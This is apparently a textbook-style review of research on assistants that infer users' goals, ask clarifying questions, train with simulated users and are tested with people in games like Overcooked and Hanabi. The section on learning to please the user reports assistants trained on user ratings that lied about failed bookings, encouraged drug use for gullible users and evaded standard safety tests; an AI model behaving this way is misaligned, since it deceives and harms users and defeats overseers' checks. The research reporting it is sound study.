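$$V_{\text{act}}=\text{value of acting now}+\mathbb{E}[\text{value of acting again after a correction}-\text{cost of the correction}]$$

In the earlier contract example, guessing was slightly better than asking, provided the chatbot always recovered from a wrong guess. If the conversation ends with the first answer, the user can't correct a wrong guess. Guessing is then worth only 6 points, compared with 9 for asking, so the chatbot should ask.

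Other systems ask whatever question would most reduce their uncertainty, which can waste the user's time. For example, an assistant may be very unsure whether a contract is for the user or for a colleague, but asking doesn't help if it would write the same summary either way.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

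REVOIR was also tested on ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct wrong answers, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. More reasoning did not make ordinary models behave the same way. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low".

REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another. Its users were also simulated. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, but real users may give vague replies or get tired of questions.

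### If the human model is wrong

Suppose the assistant's human model has the two roof probabilities swapped. The person's first block then raises the assistant's belief in the sloping roof to 0.75. The assistant places a sloping-roof block and expects to earn 0.5 points, but the true expected value is −0.5. More evidence makes the error worse. After a second block with the same two probabilities, the assistant expects 0.8 points, but the true expected value is −0.8.

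In an essay on inferring people's values from their behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe a more realistic error. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

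Checking how well a model predicts a person's actions may not reveal that it has inferred the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time.

Designers can check an inferred goal directly when they already know the person's goal. In Minecraft, the researchers gave each person a plan, so they can see whether the assistant predicted the right house. They also found that assistants trained with human models built by reinforcement learning alone did worst when paired with the other human models. The model they chose was accurate enough for the assistant to help real people. Designers can't check inferences about what someone values in life this way, because they have no plan to compare them with.

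Corrections can also limit the effect of misread blocks. With the same rates as before, the assistant is 90% sure of the sloping roof after two misread blocks. If it then places a sloping-roof block and the person breaks it, that belief falls to 33%. The correction outweighs both misreadings, provided that the assistant understands what breaking a block means.

How an assistant acts on its beliefs about the person's goal also matters. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares choosing the action that is best on average across the likely goals with pursuing one goal picked at random in proportion to its probability. On a problem where the system inferred the wrong goal, averaging failed and picking at random sometimes helped. But picking at random is less safe when pursuing one goal makes another impossible.

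### If the person has no settled goal

Assistance games usually assume that the person knows θ from the start and that it doesn't change, but many people decide what they want as they go. Someone who asks for the biggest possible house may not have considered that it would leave no room for a garden. Showing them a large house without a garden and a smaller one with a garden gives them something to react to, so it is more likely to help than asking "Are you sure?", which will probably get a yes.

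*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed goal with a set of goals that can change during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". The system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals, remove unlikely or completed ones, and rank the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, it matched what users wanted better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly.

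This approach handles a goal that the person refines, but raises a problem when the assistant can influence the goal. Ma and colleagues define the reward as the number of current goals that are satisfied. An agent trained to maximise that number could increase it by talking the shopper into goals that are easy to meet. GOOD prompts existing models rather than training on this reward, so its experiments don't test whether this would happen. The Minecraft study doesn't test unsettled goals, because every participant had a finished plan to follow.

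### Goals the designer left out

The designer also decides which goals the agent can represent. AssistanceZero can represent any arrangement of ten block types, but it can't represent a person who would rather build the house alone. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows that in a simple order-following task, a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes however many orders it observes.

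In the roof example, suppose the person wants a flat roof, but the assistant considers only pointed and sloping ones. She places five blocks, each with a probability of 0.1 under the pointed roof and 0.05 under the sloping one. Both goals explain her choices poorly, but the assistant compares them only with each other, so it ends up 97% sure that she wants a pointed roof.

The designer can partly fix this by including "something else" as a possible goal. Suppose this option starts with a probability of 1% and, under it, each block is equally likely to go in any of the four possible places. After the same five blocks, its probability is about 66%. That doesn't identify the flat roof she wants, but it gives the assistant a reason to stop building and ask. Language models can propose possibilities that the designer didn't list, as in REVOIR and GOOD, though these proposals can still leave out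 what a particular person wants.

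## Training language-model assistants with simulated users

REVOIR simulates the user's possible replies every time it has to choose between asking and answering. A developer can instead simulate users during training, so that the assistant learns a policy for when to ask. This takes many thousands of conversations, most of them while the assistant is still not good at the task, so few developers can use real people. Most use a *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation.

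### One round of training

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train an assistant in five steps:

1. Choose an intent, which is a short description of what the user wants, such as a summary of a contract for a colleague. The researchers took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, by having a language model summarise what each user was after.
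2. Show the intent to the simulator but not to the assistant. The simulator writes an opening message, such as "can you make this shorter".
3. Let the two exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or each has written five. That limit covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat.
4. Give the whole conversation and the intent to other language models that act as judges. They score the assistant from 0 to 10.
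5. Run several conversations from the same starting point, and adjust the assistant so that its replies in the better ones become more likely.

In the last step, the algorithm compares each conversation's score *R*<sub>i</sub> with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If four conversations score 9, 8, 4 and 3, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, so their values of *A* are 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. Everything the assistant wrote in a conversation gets the same credit. A clarifying question in the first message therefore gets credit for a good result five messages later, which was not possible when raters compared single replies. A pointless remark in the same conversation gets credit too, but over many conversations such remarks appear about as often in those that end badly as in those that end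 well.

The simulator has the same role as the cloned cook in Overcooked, and the assistant learns a best response to the simulator. As in an assistance game, only the simulated user is given the goal, but the assistant need not keep explicit probabilities for the possible goals.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

The credit can be more precise if the developer scores each reply separately. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this by simulating several continuations of the conversation after a reply *m* and averaging their scores:

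$$\text{value}(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\,m,\,\text{next }w\text{ turns};\,g)\big]$$

Here *g* is the user's goal and *w* is how far ahead the simulation runs. The score *R* is how well the final result meets the goal, minus a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text the user has to read and write, plus a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

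In one CollabLLM example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary chatbot wrote one immediately, but its code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user corrected it, but the final code was still wrong. CollabLLM asked about the user's requirements first, then wrote code that passed every test. A helpfulness judge that saw only the opening replies rated the code above the questions. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the questions contained no solution. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the questions scored far higher.

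Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. They compared it with the original model prompted to ask clarifying questions. In simulated conversations, one trained version solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13% of coding problems, compared with 11%. The 18.5% average improvement they report in task performance is relative, so it corresponds to a few percentage points. They also report a 46% rise in "interactivity", but the training reward included a rating of engagement, so we would expect a rise even if users gained nothing.

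CollabLLM's study with people is better evidence than its tests with simulated users. Each of 201 online workers wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, a prompted version of it, or CollabLLM. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and took 10.4% less time. The prompted model asked so many unnecessary questions that people took longer with it than with the original. Ratings of the original model fell as the conversation went on, and one participant complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

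CollabLLM sometimes asks unnecessary questions. On a reading-comprehension test it was not trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original. One participant in the writing study also said it asked for information they had already given.

### Putting a price on questions

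Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made the user's effort part of the reward. They took precise tasks, such as reports of software bugs, and had a language model write a vague version of each. The simulated user kept the precise version and had one of 20 preferences about how the agent should behave, such as asking questions only at the start. Training used 12 of these preferences.

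The reward is a task score plus two adjustments. The agent gains 0.05 if the precise version contains the answers to all the agent's questions. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require her to read documentation or explore the code, so two such questions cancel the reward for a perfect solution. The agent gains another 0.05 for respecting the user's preference and loses points for each violation.

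The table shows the results when the agent had to find which functions in a program needed changing. The task score combines how many of the right functions it found with how many wrong ones it listed.

| Trained on | Task score | Conversations with low user effort | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task score only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

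Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences. In a run without the reward for preferences, the share of replies in a data format the user had asked for fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. Adding the other two parts of the reward prevented this with almost no loss in task score. The trained agent also asked a question in every vague task, up from half of them, and still rarely asked when the request was precise.

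People were less impressed with the trained agent than the simulated users were. In 300 sessions with 33 people who could program, it got an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent fixed 71% of the bugs, the original model 70% and GPT-5 85%, so the trained agent's advantage over the original model in ratings probably came from the way it dealt with people. But it asked them more high-effort questions than the other agents did, though it had asked almost none in the simulation, so the simulator's estimates of what people find easy to answer were evidently wrong. Some people found its questions generic, and others said that it went in circles when they didn't have the details it asked for.

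### How much the choice of simulator matters

Wu et al. and Sun et al. each trained their assistants with a chatbot instructed to play a user. This is the usual approach because it needs no human data. But chatbots are more cooperative and predictable than real users. They write in well-organised sentences, whereas people phrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get annoyed.

Suh and colleagues tested whether this matters by changing only the simulator and keeping the same assistant (Qwen2.5-3B), judges, scoring rules and training algorithm. Three of the simulators were role-playing chatbots. One had only an intent and instructions, another began with a real user's opening message, and a third also had a personality, such as being impatient. For the fourth simulator, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on the users' side of WildChat, which is behaviour cloning applied to messages.

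They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from that reply.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the clone, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
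| Trained with the clone, against trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people, while training with the clone made a moderate one. People described the clone-trained assistant as more personal and aware of context, though some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something short.

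This seems to conflict with the CollabLLM study, in which training with a role-playing simulator did help people. The two studies differ in the assistant, the reward and the algorithm, so the simulator can't be the only thing that matters. Wu and colleagues also asked people to rate a finished document and the whole interaction, while Suh and colleagues counted choices between single replies. The benefit of a clarifying question comes later, so a person choosing between a question and a draft may undervalue the question. This could have hidden some benefit of both role-play training and the clone in the later study.

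Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat users, each with a checklist of what a good reply should contain. This test required few enough resources that they could repeat it with simulators of different sizes.

| Simulator used in training | Size (billions of parameters) | Wins against untrained | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
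| None | – | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 14 | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 14 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, personalities | 14 | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Same, newer model | 14 | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Same, newer model | 32 | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Clone of users | 7 | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Clone of users | 14 | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Clone of users | 32 | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Making the role-play more realistic by adding personalities closed about half the gap in checklist scores between basic role-play and the clone of the same size. Using a stronger model for the role-play did not help significantly, since a more capable chatbot writes more fluently but not more like a user. A larger clone predicts real users' messages better, and the assistant trained with the largest clone clearly beat the others. The assistant trained with the smallest clone also did better against the untrained assistant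 than the one trained with a role-playing model more than four times the clone's size.

WildBench somewhat favours the clone because its requests come from the same pool of users that the clone imitates, although the researchers kept the test conversations out of the clone's training data. The study with people doesn't have this weakness, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the clone's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in maths or coding. The 58% is therefore probably somewhat high for an assistant that people use for all kinds of tasks.

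### Testing with a simulator the assistant has never met

Testing the trained assistants with each other's simulators is like cross-play between separately trained cooks. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100. Only scores within a row are comparable, because some simulators are harder to satisfy.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personalities | Trained with the clone |
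|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Clone | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Clone of later users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on basic role-play gained 20 points with its own simulator but 12 with the clone, and people didn't notice any improvement. Testing it only with its own simulator would have made the training look very successful. The clone-trained assistant scored highest in every row, including the last, where the simulator was trained on a later set of conversations with different chatbots. With the clone as the user, the clone-trained assistant's lead over an assistant trained with role-play grew as conversations got longer.

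It is worth keeping one simulator out of training to serve as a human proxy, preferably one built from different data so that it shares fewer faults with the training simulator.

In games, agents trained with varied artificial partners have matched or beaten agents trained with clones of people. Suh and colleagues' results don't rule out the same for conversation. Their clone is more humanlike and more varied than the role-playing simulators, and they didn't train an assistant with a simulator that was as varied as the clone but less humanlike. The gains from adding personalities suggest that variety explains part of the clone's advantage. Larger clones predict real messages better, and the gains from training with them are evidence that realism matters too.

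A clone of users also becomes less reliable as training goes on. It learned from recordings of people talking to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. As the assistant changes, it produces conversations unlike any in those recordings, and it can learn to exploit the clone's unrealistic replies. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but clarifying questions are worthwhile because they improve later turns, and a short simulation captures less of that benefit. The other option is to record people using the new assistant and retrain the clone, as Carroll and colleagues proposed for Overcooked, but this brings back the cost of collecting data from people.

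### A simulated user that gives its own ratings

In these experiments, the simulator writes messages and separate judges score the replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) combines the two jobs. Before each message, its simulator privately writes down what the user thinks of the last reply, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and notes whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user is about to complain, praise or carry on.

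This is useful because people often don't say when they are dissatisfied. In one example, a user trying to connect a browser to a remote app gets an unhelpful answer and writes only "try something different". The private note contains a rating of 2 and the comment that the assistant misunderstood the setup. In the WildChat conversations the researchers used, about 85% of users' later messages contained neither complaint nor praise.

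However, the users in WildChat never wrote such notes. Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and write the notes, so they trained the simulator on that model's guesses about what users thought.

Only one of the tests used ratings from people. It drew on 909 existing conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, in which the participants had rated the assistant. The new simulators' ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models of the same sizes. The improvement was significant for the two smaller sizes but not for the largest. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

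No people tried the assistants that Naous and colleagues trained with these simulators. Instead, Gemini judged the assistants' replies on WildBench.

| Simulator used in training | Source of the reward | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Clone of users | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Clone with private notes | Separate judge | 41.1% |
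| Clone with private notes | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

The trained assistants' scores are very close, so the main benefit of training without a separate judge is that it took less than half the computation. The table also weakens the case for clones a little, because the ordinary clone beat role-play by less than one point. In the closest comparison to this set-up, Suh and colleagues found a gap of about five points between their clone and role-play with a real opening message. The simulators here were much smaller, with 4 billion parameters, and the assistant was smaller too, so the advantage of a clone may depend on model size.

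### Learning to please the user

An assistant rewarded according to a user's ratings can increase its reward by being more helpful or by getting better ratings for unhelpful replies. Predicting the user's reactions more accurately makes both easier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training an assistant on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

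The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They repeatedly collected conversations, noted which ones the simulated users liked, and trained the model on the results. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a trip and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, the assistant learned to encourage users who felt tempted by drugs or violence, because they liked the encouragement. It also learned to endorse users' political views, however extreme, and to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice if the user was likely to enjoy the result at first. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in a different family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

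Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when gameable users are rare, an assistant can increase its total reward by giving harmful advice only to them. Suppose that 98 users in 100 rate honest advice 0.9 and harmful advice 0.1, while the other two rate honest advice 0.3 and harmful advice 1. An assistant that is always honest receives a total of 88.8, and one that is always harmful receives 11.8. An assistant that can tell the users apart and is harmful only to the two gameable ones receives 90.2.

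In the experiment, the assistant learned to do this when only 2% of users were gameable. It encouraged those users and gave the rest good advice. The background information for gameable users often hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed these hints. This kind of personalisation is hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference in the assistant after training.

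Two remedies worked only partly. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the assistant remained almost as harmful in the therapy setting. Its scores on the standard tests improved, however, which would have falsely reassured a developer relying on them. The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination, which the filter was less likely to catch.

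Reading the assistant's reasoning was also an unreliable safeguard. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The model's training on ratings had not included writing out reasoning.

The experiments used simulated users in situations designed to reward bad behaviour, so they show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it would happen in a commercial chatbot. The researchers argue, plausibly, that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward such behaviour with their ratings. The harm did not get worse when they extended conversations to as many as ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better algorithms to make manipulation more effective.

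The danger depends on where the reward comes from. Suh and colleagues used judges that are separate from the simulated user and have access to the user's intent, so flattering the simulated user doesn't directly raise the score. An assistant can still learn to exploit a judge, for instance by writing longer replies if the judge scores them higher, so they tested on WildBench with different judges from those used in training. When the simulated user also rates the assistant, the reward is closer to the thumbs-up. Naous and colleagues limit the thoughts of such a simulator to what a user could notice. This makes it more realistic, but a simulated user that can't see the booking error would presumably give a high rating to a false confirmation.

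A developer can reduce this risk by giving the judge information that the user lacks, such as the booking system's error message. This works when there is a record of what happened, but it helps less with bad advice, because the harm may appear only months later and no log records it.

### Exchange without turns

Every method so far assumes that the user and the assistant take turns writing messages, each waiting for the other. People who cook together don't wait for turns. If one of them reaches for the salt a second time, the other says "you've already done that" before any goes in. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes a model that works without turns. It changes how often the assistant can observe the person and act, but doesn't introduce a new reward or a new model of the user.

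The model, TML-Interaction-Small, divides time into 200-millisecond slices. In each slice it takes in any sound, video and text that has arrived and produces up to 200 milliseconds of output, which can be silence. It can therefore listen while it talks, and speak in response to something it sees. When a task needs longer thought or a web search, it passes the whole conversation to a second model that works in the background, and brings the results into the conversation when they arrive. Most voice assistants have a separate component that estimates when the user has finished speaking. Such an assistant can agree to count a user's push-ups and then stay silent, because it responds only after the user speaks.

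The company measured speed and the handling of interruptions. On a public test, its model took 0.40 seconds to respond when a speaker finished, compared with 0.57 seconds for the fastest competitor, a version of Google's Gemini. On a test that includes interruptions, background speech and users talking to someone else, it scored 77.8, compared with 54.3 for the next best model. It did less well on tests of reasoning and following instructions, scoring 43.4 on a spoken test of this kind, compared with 48.5 for OpenAI's voice model at its highest reasoning setting. The company also made or adapted several tests, such as counting repeated movements in a video or reminding someone to breathe every four seconds, and reports that competing models stayed silent or gave wrong answers on the video tasks.

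The test with interruptions plays recorded audio to the model. A recorded speaker can't stop, rephrase or get irritated when the model cuts in, so people might not find the interruptions useful even if the model scores highly.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that people get better results when they can stay involved while the AI works, but it published no study of people working with the model. It expects the model's interactive abilities to improve as the model gets bigger, but in May its larger models were too slow to run this way. Very long sessions and poor internet connections also caused problems. Observing someone five times a second gives an assistant more evidence about her goals and beliefs, but the assistant still needs some way to learn whether she wants to hear about the salt. Later in May, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered outside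 researchers $100,000 each for projects such as independent tests of real-time interaction, safety methods fast enough for live speech and video, and ways for people to redirect an agent during a long task.

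## Testing the agent with real people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run cheaper tests first and drop the agents that fail them. An agent that passes all of these tests may still work badly with a person.

### From the cheapest test to the most expensive

Training already produces the self-play score, so it takes no extra work to get. A low score means that the agent can't do the task even with a partner that shares its habits, but a high score is very little help in predicting how it will do with other partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

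Cross-play requires several training runs. A low score shows that there is a problem but not what caused it. Gessler and colleagues, for example, traced most failures in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar situations. A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't necessarily mean that agents work well with strangers. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Kang and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 103 in self-play and 107 in cross-play, while agents trained by their own method scored 246 and 168, doing better with strangers despite a much larger gap. A harder version of the test uses partners trained by other methods, which takes more work but covers a wider range of habits.

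A human proxy requires recordings of people. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked how well tests with artificial partners predict the results of a trial with people. They ranked five training methods by their scores with people in two kitchens, then by their scores with each of three kinds of artificial partner. The table shows how closely each artificial partner's ranking matched the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

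| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Clones of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents with preferences of their own | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Ordinary self-play ranked last in every test, with or without people, but the rankings of the other four methods differed. In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first when tested with self-play agents ranked fourth with people. Tests without people therefore seem better at catching a bad agent than at choosing between decent ones, although five methods in two kitchens are too few to trust the exact figures.

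The partners in the last row resemble those in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, with the ordinary reward included to discourage sabotage. They can be made without recordings, but agents that trained with similar partners may have an advantage in the test.

Wang and colleagues also changed the scoring. They divide the agent's score with each partner π<sub>k</sub> by the score of an agent trained specifically for that partner:

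$$\frac{J(\pi_k,\pi_A)}{J(\pi_k,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_k))}$$

where BR(π<sub>k</sub>) is the best response to π<sub>k</sub>. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a novice and 120 with an expert. If the best possible scores are 80 and 200, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.60, so the agent has more to learn about working with experts. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the existing methods, which did worse by this measure with the more skilled half of the partners.

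### Hanabi proxies, and what a fixed partner can hide

The most thorough attempt to build human proxies is the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a public test for Hanabi agents. Dizdarević and colleagues first trained models to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players share written conventions. The models learned the conventions but played badly in unfamiliar positions, and in three-player games with copies of themselves they lost all their lives about 70% of the time.

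The researchers then trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone, similar to the one used for Diplodocus in Diplomacy. This cut the share of three-player games that ended with a score of zero to about 0.3%. The resulting proxies were slightly worse than the clones at predicting people's moves. In two-player games, a proxy's most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clone's. The proxies gave hints about as often as people do, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

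Entrants don't receive the proxies, so they can't tune an agent to the proxies' quirks. They register in advance, and their agents play 1,000 games through a server. Entrants can train on 3,079 of the human games. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts people's moves. The table shows the first two-player results. The prediction penalty is the average −log *p*, as before.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Prediction penalty |
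|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.0 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone from the public games | 2.1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| The proxies with each other | 22.8 | 23 | 0.54 |

The clone predicted people better than any other entrant but was by far the worst partner, so a good prediction score can't replace testing an agent in games. The Other-Play agent's median score is five points above its mean because it played many good games, but a large number of disastrous ones pulled the mean down. Designers should therefore report how often a team fails completely as well as its average score.

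The proxies remember the current game, so they can respond to a surprising hint. But unlike people, they don't learn from one game to the next, so testing with them can make an agent look worse or better than it is. In the counter example, a proxy that walks clockwise 80% of the time earns 2 points a lap with an agent that always walks anticlockwise. A person would probably notice this after a few collisions and start walking the same way as the agent, which would bring the score close to 10 points a lap.

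Suppose the agent changes direction after every collision. With a proxy that always walks clockwise, it collides at most once and then earns 10 points on every lap. But a person may also turn round after a collision, in which case the two collide again on the next lap and can keep doing so for some time.

The Hanabi proxies also represent players who know one website's conventions, so an agent's good score with them is weak evidence of how well it would play with newcomers. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of the proxies would be to have people play with them, but leave this to future work.

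### Why ratings belong beside scores

Early tests of learned agents with people mostly reported scores. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, showed what scores can miss. They had 29 people each play three games with a learned Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules. The order varied, and participants didn't know which partner was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it.

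There was no detectable difference in score between games played with the learned agent and games played with SmartBot (*p* = .71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it played better. Three people scored 24 points out of 25 in a game with the learned agent. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 with that agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

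Experienced players disliked the learned agent most. After it ignored several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people rated their workload as low because they had given up on working with the agent, so a low rating isn't always a good sign. The study had only 29 participants, too few to establish that the two agents were equally good, but enough to detect the large difference in preference.

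People like some learned agents. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play Hanabi with two of eight agents. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning were among the highest rated. People's scores with an agent correlated only weakly with their ratings of its teamwork (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). The agents' scores with partners trained by other methods did not reliably predict people's ratings.

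Siu and colleagues also gave people a button to press when the agent made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a card the agent had played, 43% were for cards that were unplayable according to information the agent already had. The researchers estimate that an agent's rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it wasted a card known to be playable on one more move in a hundred. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of moves when playing with other agents. Still, it seems worth checking an agent for obvious blunders before testing it with people.

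Scores and ratings have agreed more often in Overcooked than in Hanabi. Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of Overcooked agents were generally consistent with the scores, and in the November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, the highest-scoring agent also got the best ratings. One likely reason is that an agent that gets in its partner's way in Overcooked both annoys the partner and lowers the score by delaying the cooking. In Hanabi, an agent can score well with moves that look like blunders to its partner.

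*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two standard questionnaires. One asks about a partner's conduct in a single session, such as whether it made its aims clear. The other asks whether the pair felt like a team, including whether the person felt she had contributed. Across three studies with 409 people, answers to the questionnaires distinguished more cooperative partners from less cooperative ones.

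In the Hanabi study, 94 students played with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. They found out what each partner was after playing with it but before rating it, so their ratings may partly reflect what they think of machines. A designer who wants ratings of behaviour alone should reveal what each partner was only after people have rated it.

### When the agent is too fast

An agent can also fail because it acts at the wrong speed. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this by changing only how fast a self-play Overcooked policy acted. In the first study, 91 people played 20 games each with an agent that acted on every frame. In the second, 85 people played with the same policy, slowed to act at intervals drawn from games between people. The comparison teams were 62 pairs of people, as well as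 pairs of agents at each speed.

When paired with the fast agent, people did more of every job than the agent did: filling pots, plating soup and delivering it. The work was more specialised with the slowed agent, which concentrated on onions while people did more of the plating and delivery. A measure of how evenly the pair shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39, a moderately large change relative to the variation between teams. Teams of a person and either version of the agent did no better than teams of two people.

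The researchers also divided each mixed team's score by that of the better unmixed team, whether two people or two agents. This ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one. But slowing the agent also lowered the score of two agents playing together, so the ratio would have risen even if the mixed teams had delivered no more soup. Suppose two people deliver 10 soups and two fast agents deliver 58. A ratio of 0.13 then means the mixed team delivered about 7.5 soups. If two slowed agents deliver no more than 10, a ratio of 0.75 also means 7.5 soups. Roessling and colleagues write that slowing the agent did not improve overall team performance.

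The change in who did what is better evidence that timing is a separate cause of failure. The policy was the same in both studies, so a difference in conventions can't explain the change. People may have been unable to keep up with such a fast agent, or the agent may have worked badly with slower partners because it had trained only with copies of itself acting at its own speed. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents with partners of varied speeds. If an agent trained this way worked well with people at full speed, the fault would lie mainly in the original agent's training.

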